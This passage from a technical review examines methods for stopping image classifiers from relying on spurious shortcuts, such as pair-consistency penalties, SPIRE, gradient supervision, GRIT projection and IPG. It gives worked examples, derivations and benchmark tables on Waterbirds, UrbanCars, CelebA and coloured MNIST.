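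Another control, spectral decoupling, penalises the size of the logits on every image and ignores the pairing. Trained on the same originals and targeted edits, it reached 93.5% on Camelyon, the same as LAM, so the gain there may come from regularisation in general rather than the pairing. On iWildCam it reached only 32.7, below plain augmentation, so regularisation in general doesn't explain LAM's gain there, which was its largest.

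LAM helped less when added to a stronger training method. CLIP models are pretrained on captioned images, and the researchers fine-tuned two large ones using captions as well as images. With the same targeted edits, adding LAM to this method raised the iWildCam score from 44.3 to 45.6 for one model and from 47.1 to 48.7 for the other. They give no standard deviations for these runs.

### Counting copies before crediting the penalty

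A pair penalty needs at least two versions of an image in the same training step, while standard augmentation uses one random version at a time. Training with the penalty can therefore give better results just because each step includes more versions of an image. Botev, Bauer and De (2022) controlled for this in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* by using the same number of random versions per image, $K$, with and without the penalty, and keeping the total batch size fixed. They tuned the learning rate and length of training for each value of $K$.

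The penalty is the KL divergence between the predictions for two versions of the same image, averaged over all such pairs, with $\lambda = 1$ throughout.

| Network and dataset | One version | Several versions | Several versions and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 ($K = 16$) | 74.1% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| NF-ResNet-101, ImageNet ($K = 8$) | 78.2% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| NFNet-F0, ImageNet ($K = 8$) | 80.3% | 81.3% | 81.9% |

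The penalty adds 0.6 to 0.9 points. The first and last columns differ by 1.6 to 1.9 points, but at least half of that difference comes from the additional versions. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation over five runs was 0.1 points in both arms with 16 versions, so the gain there is clear. The ImageNet figures come from single runs.

Plain augmentation already acts as a weak pair penalty, which is one reason the gain is modest. In a two-class problem, suppose two versions of an image have logits $m + \delta$ and $m - \delta$ for the correct class. For small $\delta$, their average classification loss is

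$$\ln(1 + e^{-m}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that corresponds to the logit $m$. The second term grows with the disagreement. The KL penalty is about $2p(1-p)\delta^2$, so adding it with $\lambda = 1$ makes the pressure to agree five times as strong. Both terms fade as $p$ approaches 1.

Botev and colleagues also tested objectives without this built-in pressure. One averages the logits of all versions and computes a single loss from the average. If two versions have logits of 9 and −3, the average is 3 and the loss is 0.05, although the network gets the second version wrong. Averaging the two separate losses gives 1.52. On CIFAR-100 with 16 versions, averaging the logits reached only 64.3%, and adding the penalty raised this by 11.6 points to 75.9%. With averaged losses, the penalty added 0.9 points and reached the same accuracy.

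The penalty's strength mattered little over a wide range, and $\lambda = 1$ was close to the best value for both the WideResNet and the NF-ResNet-101. The gain also stayed about the same for wider and deeper networks on CIFAR-100. However, these experiments don't test shortcuts, because the edits were random crops, flips and, for one network, RandAugment, and the test photographs came from the same source as the training ones.

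### Which distance works best

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, compared six distances between the logits of an image and its edited copy, with plain augmentation as the control. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and three kinds of edit: removing fine detail, rotating the image by up to 60 degrees, and changing the contrast, including swapping light and dark. For rotation and contrast, they trained the network on the original images and one extreme edit (60 degrees, or the negative image), then tested it on the whole range. *Robust accuracy* in their study is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every edit in the range.

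| CIFAR-10 edit | Plain augmentation | Squared differences | Absolute differences | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less fine detail | 86.3 / 76.5 | 82.0 / 79.4 | 82.8 / 79.1 | 84.6 / 75.6 |
| Rotation | 81.1 / 49.0 | 78.1 / 51.1 | 80.3 / 50.7 | 80.4 / 46.6 |
| Contrast | 85.2 / 77.7 | 86.9 / 83.4 | 88.8 / 83.1 | 83.4 / 79.5 |

Each cell gives accuracy on unedited images, then robust accuracy, both in percent. The penalty on squared logit differences raised robust accuracy by 2.1 to 5.7 points, but it lowered accuracy on unedited images by 4.3 points for fine detail and 3.0 for rotation. On MNIST, where plain augmentation already scored above 93% on every edit, the penalty's gains were between zero and two points.

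Wang and colleagues recommend squared differences between logits over absolute differences, but the evidence for this choice is weak. On CIFAR-10, the two were within 0.4 points of each other in robust accuracy, and absolute differences gave higher accuracy on unedited images each time. Squared differences did better on rotated images (55.2% against 40.7%) in a separate invariance test, which measures how often the versions of one image are nearest neighbours in the network's output. Matching probabilities, or the features one layer before the logits, gave substantially worse results than matching logits.

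Tuning favoured the penalties. The researchers tried eight weights between $10^{-7}$ and 1 for each penalty and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy, while plain augmentation had no weight to tune. Even so, the KL penalty scored 2.4 points below plain augmentation on rotated images. That deficit is probably due to chance, because a weight of $10^{-7}$ is practically plain augmentation and the standard deviation was 4.5 points. On MNIST, one KL result was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 41 points, probably because one of the three runs collapsed to guessing.

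Wang and colleagues also compared their method with networks designed to handle rotation. The penalty and its edits raised an ordinary network's average accuracy on moderately rotated images from 45.4% to 66.5%. The comparison didn't include plain augmentation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalty.

Matching all the logits did better than KL in Wang and colleagues' experiments but worse than KL in the LAM experiments. The type of edit may explain part of the difference. Rotating or darkening a CIFAR-10 image usually keeps the evidence for all ten classes, so matching every logit does little harm, but the targeted edits in the LAM experiments often delete background objects, which can be evidence for other classes. The type of edit cannot explain all of the difference, because matching all the logits also did worse than plain augmentation on four of the five datasets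 with RandAugment, which does not cut objects out of their scenes. Large pretrained networks and many-class datasets may also respond differently, but neither study tested that.

### When a loss on pairs costs balanced accuracy

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) studied classifiers that rely on one object to detect another. A network that detected tennis rackets in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, found 86.6% of the rackets in images with people and 41.2% in images without. Hiding the people changed the network's answer in 63% of the images that had both people and rackets.

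Their method, SPIRE, is a form of plain augmentation that uses the outlines to add or remove either object. It chooses the edits so that the two objects become independent in the training set. Suppose that 100 of 200 images contain a racket, 100 contain a person, and 90% of the images with a person also contain a racket:

| Images with | Original | After SPIRE | After removing the racket from a copy of each racket image |
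|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 100 |

In the last column, a racket still appears in 47% of the images with a person but in only 9% of the others, so the person remains a useful clue. Every image with something edited out has the label "no racket", so traces of the edit become a new shortcut. SPIRE avoids both problems in this case.

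Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with five earlier methods. One of them, *gradient supervision*, adds a loss on pairs with different labels, such as a photograph with a racket and a copy without it. Teney and colleagues proposed it in 2020. Write $x$ for the copy without the racket, $x'$ for the photograph with it, and $g$ for the gradient of the racket score at $x$, which is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest. The extra loss is

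$$1 - \cos(g,\; x' - x)$$

The loss is zero when the score is sensitive to exactly what the edit changed. If an image had only two numbers, one for the racket and one for the person, adding a racket might change them by (2, 0). The loss would then be 0.55 for a gradient of (1, 2) and zero for a gradient of (1, 0). A pair penalty keeps the output the same when the shortcut changes, whereas gradient supervision controls how the output responds when the core feature changes.

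Plumb and colleagues tested eight pairs of objects, training on 2,000 images at a time. They varied the share of images with the second object that also contained the first, from 2.5% to 97.5%. *Balanced accuracy* measures performance when the two objects are independent and each image type is equally common.

SPIRE raised balanced accuracy more than the earlier methods did. Most of the earlier methods helped when the share was at least 90%, but only one, which does not use pairs, helped when it was below 50%, and only slightly. Gradient supervision greatly narrowed the accuracy gaps between images with and without the second object. But at shares below 90%, it lowered balanced accuracy, so part of the narrowing came from doing worse on images where the shortcut had helped.

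The methods used different edits, so this result does not isolate the effect of the extra loss. For gradient supervision, Plumb and colleagues removed only the main object, as in the last column of the table, and filled the hole with a generated background. For SPIRE, they added and removed both objects and covered removed ones with grey boxes. In an appendix, they dropped the gradient term from gradient supervision and used grey boxes there too. Its balanced accuracy was still worse than SPIRE's, which suggests that the choice of edits was at least part of the problem.

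Plumb and colleagues also selected the weight of the gradient term on a single pair of objects, bottles and people, at a share of 95%. A weight that suits such a strong correlation may be too large for a weak one. Extra loss terms might also fail, they suggest, by interfering with training or by acting too locally, since changing the gradient at one image need not change the predictions for images far from it. They did not add a pair loss to SPIRE's own images, although they note that this would be possible.

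### A 2026 comparison without a pair penalty

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways to repair a classifier that relies on a shortcut. Two of them, Group DRO and DFR, also appear in earlier comparisons. Two others estimate a direction for the shortcut in the network's internal features. One then removes that direction from every image's features, and the other penalises the network's sensitivity to it. None of the five methods is a pair penalty.

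The fifth, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to find a small change that flips the classifier's prediction, and adds such images to the training set to break the shortcut's link with the label. Delzer and Bender found it the most consistently effective of the five. They describe it as data augmentation, so its success supports the use of counterfactual images but doesn't show whether a penalty would add anything. Bender is the first author of the 2023 paper they cite for CFKD, so their finding is less independent than an outside replication.

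Delzer and Bender's setting is harder than most benchmarks. The training sets are small, and the shortcut is very strong and equally so in the training and validation sets, so the rare groups have hardly any validation images. They found that this makes model selection and tuning unreliable. A pair penalty would probably have the same problem, since most of the gains in this section depend on the choice of $\lambda$, which in several cases was made using images from new places or edited test images.

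### Gains and spreads side by side

The gains below are in points, relative to plain augmentation unless otherwise noted in the row. The last column gives the standard deviations without and with the extra term.

| Comparison | Same edited images? | Gain from the extra term | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAM, iWildCam, targeted edits | yes, but perhaps used differently | +4.7 | 0.4 and 0.2, three runs |
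| LAM, ImageNet-9, targeted edits | yes, but perhaps used differently | +2.1 | 1.0 and 0.2, three runs |
| LAM, Camelyon, targeted edits | yes, but perhaps used differently | +3.0 | 0.9 and 1.8, three runs |
| Matching all logits, iWildCam, targeted edits | yes, but perhaps used differently | −2.2 | 0.4 and 0.5, three runs |
| Botev and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | yes | +0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1, five runs |
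| Botev and colleagues, ImageNet, two networks | yes | +0.8 and +0.6 | single runs |
| Wang and colleagues, squared differences, CIFAR-10 rotation | yes | +2.1 robust, −3.0 unedited | 0.4 and 1.0 for robust accuracy, three runs |
| Wang and colleagues, KL, CIFAR-10 rotation | yes | −2.4 robust, −0.7 unedited | 0.4 and 4.5 for robust accuracy, three runs |
| Plumb and colleagues, gradient supervision against ordinary training | no | lower balanced accuracy at shares below 90% | eight runs per pair of objects, shown only as averaged curves |
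| Delzer and Bender, five repair methods | no | no pair penalty tested | – |

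## GRIT: removing the directions in which paired images differ

A pair penalty discourages a classifier from using whatever differs within pairs, but the differing features stay in the data and someone has to choose λ. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter method, which finds the directions in which paired images differ, deletes them from the features, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. They first called this noisy counterfactual matching. In a later revision, they renamed it GRIT and compared it with a pair penalty on the same pairs.

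### From pair differences to a projection

GRIT takes features from an existing network and does not train that network any further. The main experiments use CLIP, whose image encoder turns each picture into a vector $z$ of 512 numbers. For each of $k$ pairs, GRIT subtracts one image's vector from the other's to get a difference $\delta_j$. It then forms the matrix

$$\tilde\Sigma = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\delta_j\delta_j^\top$$

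The eigenvectors of this pair covariance are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue is the average squared length of the differences along its direction. GRIT collects the $r$ directions with the largest eigenvalues in a matrix $U_r$ and replaces every feature vector, in training and in testing, by

$$z - U_r U_r^\top z$$

GRIT removes the directions in which paired images differ, so any classifier trained on the result makes the same prediction for two images that differ only along those directions. The pairs need no class labels, because GRIT uses them only to find the directions to remove.

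GRIT keeps the average difference, which an ordinary covariance calculation would subtract. If every difference is a bird on land minus the same bird on water, that average is the clearest evidence of the background direction.

With exact pairs, each independent difference reveals one shortcut direction. In a simulation with 100 features, 20 of them shortcuts, 20 exact pairs were enough to match a classifier trained on the test distribution. Noisy pairs also differ slightly in their core features, so removing every direction in which they differ would remove useful information. GRIT therefore removes only the $r$ directions in which the pairs differ most. If $r$ is too small, some of the shortcut remains, and if it is too large, GRIT removes core features too.

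Removing one direction too many can raise the loss only slightly. If the features have an average square of at most 1 in every direction, and the best classifier without shortcuts has a weight of $b$ on the extra direction, Bai and colleagues show that removing it raises the logistic loss by at most $b^2/8$. This bound is 0.005 for a weight of 0.2 and 0.125 for a weight of 1.

### Stronger edits, same projection

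Bai and colleagues illustrate how GRIT differs from a pair penalty with two collections of pairs that have two features each. The pair covariance is diag(4, 1) in one collection and diag(9, 1) in the other. Suppose the first feature is the shortcut and the second is the core feature. The edits change the shortcut more strongly in the second collection, but the shortcut varies more than the core feature in both. GRIT with $r = 1$ therefore removes the shortcut and trains the same classifier on both collections.

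The pair penalty is $\lambda(4w_s^2 + w_c^2)$ for the first collection and $\lambda(9w_s^2 + w_c^2)$ for the second. Adding these penalties with $\lambda = 1$ to the two-feature model from the worked example gives:

| Training | Weights (core, shortcut) | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.167, 0.667) | 9.0% |
| Penalty, covariance diag(4, 1) | (0.288, 0.136) | 69.7% |
| Penalty, covariance diag(9, 1) | (0.311, 0.067) | 78.2% |
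| GRIT, either covariance | (0.5, 0) | 84.1% |

A larger $\lambda$ does not close the gap. As $\lambda$ grows, accuracy on reversed shortcuts approaches 77.2% for the first collection and 81.3% for the second, because the penalty also shrinks the core weight and the two weights keep a fixed ratio.

GRIT depends on the order of the eigenvalues. If an editor changes the core feature more than the shortcut, giving diag(1, 4), GRIT removes the core feature and keeps the shortcut, and its accuracy on reversed shortcuts is 2.3%. The penalty with $\lambda = 1$ scores 9.0%, the same as ERM.

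### What noise costs a penalty

Suppose each pair difference contains random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, on top of the intended change. With many pairs, the pair covariance approaches $\Sigma + \sigma^2 I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the clean differences and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty on a weight vector $w$ is then $\lambda w^\top\Sigma w + \lambda\sigma^2\|w\|^2$. The second term penalizes the core weights too, and adding more pairs does not remove it.

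Bai and colleagues bound the resulting loss after the shortcut shifts at test time. Let $v$ be the best classifier that ignores the shortcut, $g$ the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ among the shortcut directions, and $\rho$ the size of the shift. The third term of their bound for the penalty is, with many pairs,

$$\frac{\lambda\sigma^2\|v\|^2}{2} + \frac{\rho^2}{8\lambda(g+\sigma^2)}$$

The first part is the price of shrinking the core weights, and the second is the price of the weight that remains on the shortcut. The proof compares the trained classifier $w$ with $v$. Because $w$ minimises the loss plus the penalty, and the penalty is quadratic, the loss of $w$ exceeds that of $v$ by at most

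$$\lambda\big[v^\top\tilde\Sigma v - w^\top\tilde\Sigma w - (v-w)^\top\tilde\Sigma(v-w)\big]$$

The core part of this expression is largest when the core weights of $w$ are half those of $v$, which gives $\lambda\sigma^2\|v\|^2/2$. If the shortcut weights have length $u$, they contribute at most $-2\lambda(g+\sigma^2)u^2$. The shift adds at most $\rho u$ to the loss. The second part of the formula is the largest value of $\rho u - 2\lambda(g+\sigma^2)u^2$ over all $u$.

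Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho}{2\sigma\|v\|\sqrt{g+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{remaining cost} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma\|v\|}{2\sqrt{g+\sigma^2}}$$

With $g$, $\rho$ and $\|v\|$ all equal to 1, the best $\lambda$ is about 5.0 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.89 for $\sigma = 0.5$, which leaves costs of about 0.05 and 0.22. Tuning the penalty on clean pairs and then applying it to noisy ones can greatly increase the cost. For example, using $\lambda = 5$ when $\sigma = 0.5$ raises it from about 0.22 to 0.645.

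Noise that is equal in every direction does not harm GRIT in this way. Adding $\sigma^2 I$ to a matrix raises all of its eigenvalues by the same amount and leaves its eigenvectors unchanged, so the largest directions are still the shortcut directions. Noise matters only because a finite number of pairs gives an imperfect estimate of them. With $d$ features, the error in the estimated directions is, up to a constant factor, about

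$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt g} + \frac{\sigma^2}{g}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{g}\cdot\frac{d}{k}$$

which goes to zero as the number of pairs $k$ grows. The formula also contains a warning about weak shortcuts. If the pairs hardly vary one of the shortcuts, $g$ is small and the error can be large even when $\sigma$ is modest.

### Known shortcuts and controlled noise

Upper bounds alone cannot show that one method does better than another. Bai and colleagues therefore built CueMNIST, a version of MNIST with a coloured frame and a coloured header. Each colour matches the label in 95% of training images. The classifier uses 96 features, and exactly two known directions carry the shortcuts. The table gives accuracy when both colours match the wrong class, averaged over ten random versions of the dataset.

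| Pairs | Noise σ | Pair penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.1 | 63.8% | 60.5% |
| 256 | 0.1 | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 0.3 | 39.1% | 35.9% |

Removing the two true directions gives 80.3%, which GRIT with 4,096 pairs nearly matches. The penalty does no better with more than 256 pairs, as the theory predicts. But its strength was at the top of the tested range in nine of the ten versions with 4,096 pairs, so a stronger penalty might have done somewhat better.

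GRIT does worse than the consistency penalty when pairs are few or very noisy. The directions it removes are then only partly right, and the rest of the shortcut goes unpenalised, while the consistency penalty applies some penalty to every direction in which the pairs differ. This is a practical disadvantage because most people would have only a small set of imperfect pairs.

The error of the estimated directions fell from 0.064 with 256 pairs to 0.016 with 4,096. The formula gives 0.071 and 0.017, a closer match than one should expect, since its constant is unknown. The test also favored GRIT by using the correct $r$, which nobody knows for photographs.

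### Tests on frozen CLIP features

Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on real image features in three ways: without using the pairing, with a penalty on squared logit differences, and with GRIT.

| Dataset and base method | No pair term | Pair penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ERM | 17.0% | 57.2% | 67.9% |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 52.7% | 66.8% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 79.8% | 81.7% | 81.9% |

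The figures are averages over ten runs. They give test accuracy on coloured MNIST, where the colours mostly reverse, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

The first column counts as plain augmentation on some datasets, including Waterbirds. There, the researchers copied 240 birds onto the opposite background and used these copies to replace the 240 original training images with unusual backgrounds. Every arm, including ERM, trained on both images of all 240 pairs as labelled examples. The penalty and GRIT used only one more piece of information, which images belong together. This added 14.2 points with the penalty and 17.4 with GRIT.

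On coloured MNIST, the 256 recoloured digits went into the penalty and the projection but not into the labelled training set, so the gain of 40 to 51 points is over training without the edits. Plain augmentation would probably have helped very little, though, because 256 copies among 50,000 training images leave the link between colour and label almost intact.

The Waterbirds comparison is fair but narrow, because it uses so few copies. The rare groups are no larger than in the original dataset, so the background still predicts the label very well. This is exactly the situation in which a pair constraint has an advantage in the two-feature model. The result is only weak evidence about what happens when every bird has a copy.

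GRIT added only 2.1 points to Group DRO, which already gives more weight to the rare groups, so most of the benefit that pairs bring to ERM is also available from group labels. With Group DRO, GRIT's lead over the penalty was 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from −0.44 to 0.95. With RDM, which matches the distribution of losses between environments, the penalty was ahead, 78.6% to 76.3%. The runs differed only in their training seeds and all used the same pairs, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different set of 240 birds.

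The baseline is also unstable. In the first version of the paper, ERM on CLIP features had a worst-group accuracy of 78.1% on a differently constructed Waterbirds set, and removing the pair directions raised it to 81.2%. In that version, replacing the counterfactuals with cruder pairs was much worse than using no pairs. Worst-group accuracy was 52.1% with nearest neighbours and 26.9% with random pairs. Nearest neighbours did help on PACS, where no counterfactual pairs were available, raising accuracy from 93.7% to 95.3%.

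### Two shortcuts in UrbanCars

A projection can remove only directions in which the pairs differ. In CueMNIST, pairs that varied only one of the two colours gave 0.02% accuracy when both colours were misleading. Making the second colour vary weakly, with an eigenvalue of 1/64, raised this only to 3.4%.

UrbanCars is a more natural test, whose images combine a car, a background and another object. The task is to tell urban from country cars, and the background and the object each agree with the label in 95% of the training images. Only 20 of the 8,000 training images have both a misleading background and a misleading object. Bai and colleagues made pairs by changing either the background or the object. The rows below differ in what the pairs vary, but the total is always 256 pairs.

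| Pairs | Worst group, penalty | Worst group, GRIT | GRIT, only background misleading | GRIT, only object misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background changes | 52.9% | 56.7% | 88.5% | 68.4% |
| Object changes | 42.6% | 43.8% | 53.9% | 94.1% |
| 128 of each | 68.3% | 71.9% | 79.1% | 85.1% |

ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 20.4% on UrbanCars, but it did not train on any of the pair images, so UrbanCars does not test plain augmentation. Using pairs of only one kind more than doubled that accuracy, and mixing the two kinds gave 15 points more than the better kind alone. With 2,048 pairs of each kind, worst-group accuracy rose to 77.4%.

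The right mix of background and object pairs is not obvious. Changing the background moves the CLIP features much further than changing the object does (the average squared length of the change is 3.8 times as large), so background directions dominate the pair covariance. One attempt to compensate used 54 background pairs and 202 object pairs, which gave the two kinds about the same total squared length. Accuracy rose where only the object was misleading, but worst-group accuracy fell to 67.9%.

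All of these gains depend on the validation set. The researchers chose the settings by the accuracy of the worst of eight labelled groups, which required identifying both shortcuts in the validation images. When they instead weighted the groups by their frequency in training, GRIT's worst-group accuracy with mixed pairs fell from 71.9% to 51.7%, compared with 49.3% for background pairs alone under the same rule. The penalty's accuracy fell further, to between 30% and 33% for every mixture, because this rule chose the weakest available penalty in 12 of 15 cases.

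### When covering one shortcut hurts

Alavi explains why partial coverage can raise worst-group accuracy and still make some images harder to classify. In his model, the core feature and the shortcuts are independent given the label, and training randomises some of the shortcuts in every image. Each remaining feature that agrees with the label with probability $q$ gets a *salience* of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. The classifier adds up the saliences of the features pointing to each class and predicts the class with the larger total.

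Suppose that the core feature is right 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 85%. Their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. For images with an intact core feature, the balance is:

| Edits randomise | Only background misleading | Only watermark misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | +0.99 | +3.41 | −2.48 |
| the watermark | −0.75 | +5.14 | −0.75 |
| the background | +3.93 | +0.46 | +0.46 |
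| both | +2.20 | +2.20 | +2.20 |

Randomising the watermark makes the classifier fail on images where only the background is misleading. It classified these correctly before because the watermark helped offset the background. The worst case still improves, from −2.48 to −0.75. Alavi proves that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model, though it can lower the accuracy of individual groups. Randomising the background alone is enough here, because the core feature outweighs the watermark, so full coverage is unnecessary.

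The GRIT results on UrbanCars fit this pattern when GRIT is compared with an ERM classifier that uses the same optimiser settings, chosen by training-weighted accuracy. Pairs with different backgrounds lowered accuracy from 81.5% to 69.0% on images where only the object was misleading. Pairs with different objects lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 53.9% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 27.4% to 49.3% with the background pairs and to 44.0% with the object pairs.

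Alavi also tested the rule on cat and dog photographs with four artificial shortcuts, training networks with all 16 combinations of covered shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0% with no coverage to 70.9% with full coverage. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. For groups whose misleading shortcuts were all covered already, the rule predicted that covering another shortcut would not change accuracy, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. This was probably because the core feature was hard to recognise and the remaining shortcuts had been helping the networks classify some images correctly.

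Partial coverage also lowers the share of bad edits that the classifier can tolerate. In the example above, if only the background is covered, the classifier fails on its worst group once more than 6% of the edits swap the object for one of the other class. The limit rises to 50% when both shortcuts are covered. On Waterbirds with watermarks, 5% bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only backgrounds varied. Alavi's limits, computed in advance, were too optimistic, and he later corrected them to account for the smaller number of waterbirds.

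His theory concerns training on randomised images without a pair term, while the network experiments add a consistency penalty. The additive rule therefore describes the effect of coverage in general and gives no reason to prefer one way of using the pairs over another.

### Frozen features and a linear subspace

GRIT's guarantee assumes that the shortcut lies in a linear subspace of the features, and that the label depends on the remaining features in the same way in training and at test. CLIP's features do not separate this cleanly into shortcut and core parts. On UrbanCars, the background differences needed 151 directions to account for 90% of their squared length, and the object differences needed 166. The two sets of directions also overlapped strongly. Although a person sees each shortcut as a single thing, removing either one completely could remove a large share of the 512 feature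 directions, including some that carry core information.

A nonlinear classifier trained on the projected features would still completely ignore the removed directions. Using one would not help if the features themselves mixed core and shortcut information nonlinearly.

Freezing the network also limits what the classifier can learn. Alavi fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 on UrbanCars with exact background and object swaps and reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, compared with GRIT's 71.9%. He edited every training image, while GRIT had 256 pairs, so this is not a controlled comparison.

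All the main GRIT comparisons used pairs made by recolouring digits or pasting parts of images together. Even these pairs were not quite exact. On Waterbirds, one image of each pair was a compressed JPEG and the other an uncompressed composite. Repeated photographs or scans are the most attractive source of pairs because nobody has to identify the shortcut, but they would differ in many more ways. GRIT looks so good in theory when the noise is equal in every direction, which is unlikely for such pairs.

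### Correcting the gradient

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs to train the whole network. Its method, IPG, makes two updates in every training step, one to bring the paired images closer together and one for the classification task.

The update for the pairs compares how much each feature contributes to each class score, whereas logit attribution matching compares these contributions only for the labelled class. The update's loss is the distance between the contributions for the two images in a pair, plus a term that prevents a constant output by keeping images of different classes at least a fixed margin apart. This term requires class labels for the pairs, which GRIT does not need.

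IPG then measures the fraction of pairs in the batch whose two images receive different predicted classes. If this fraction is at or above a threshold, the classification gradient may be pulling the network back towards the shortcut, so IPG rescales it to a fixed share of the length of the pair gradient. Below the threshold, IPG only caps it at twice the length of the pair gradient. For example, if the pair gradient has length 2, the classification gradient has length 5 and the share is 0.1, the classification gradient shrinks to 0.2 in the first case and to 4 in the second. The balance between the two goals therefore changes during training, whereas a pair penalty has a constant $\lambda$. IPG still has settings to choose, and the best threshold was 0.1 on coloured MNIST and about 0.5 on CelebA.

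On coloured MNIST, IPG reached 72.8% with 1,208 pairs (3.2% of the training set), 71.2% with 124 pairs and 67.6% with 40. Surner and colleagues compare the 72.8% with 69.3% for noisy counterfactual matching and attribute the difference to IPG's ability to learn nonlinear invariances. The comparison is uneven because they tuned IPG on a validation set taken from the test distribution, while the 69.3% comes from validation on the training distribution. With validation on the test distribution, noisy counterfactual matching scored 71.4%. IPG also trained a small network from scratch, while noisy counterfactual matching used CLIP.

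The Waterbirds result is more striking. In Surner and colleagues' version, every training image has the expected background, so Group DRO has no rare groups to emphasise. With 124 pairs made by swapping backgrounds, IPG had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 37.9% for ERM and 56.7% for the best competing method, which guides the network's attention with language. But none of the competing methods used the swapped images, even as ordinary labelled examples. Plain augmentation with them might have helped a good deal, since the original training set has no counterexamples.

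IPG's extra update makes training take about three times as long as ERM when each step uses as many pairs as labelled images. With a quarter as many pairs, training takes about 1.5 times as long and accuracy is similar. A proof that the pair loss keeps falling while too many pairs disagree assumes the loss is convex, which it isn't for a neural network.

On CelebA, a diffusion model changed each person's gender and was supposed to keep their hair colour and identity. GRIT raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% for ERM to 74.7% (standard deviation 8.1 points over ten runs), while Group DRO reached 88.9%. Surner and colleagues blame the quality of the pairs, because changing the gender often changes the hairstyle too, and generated faces differ from photographs in other ways.
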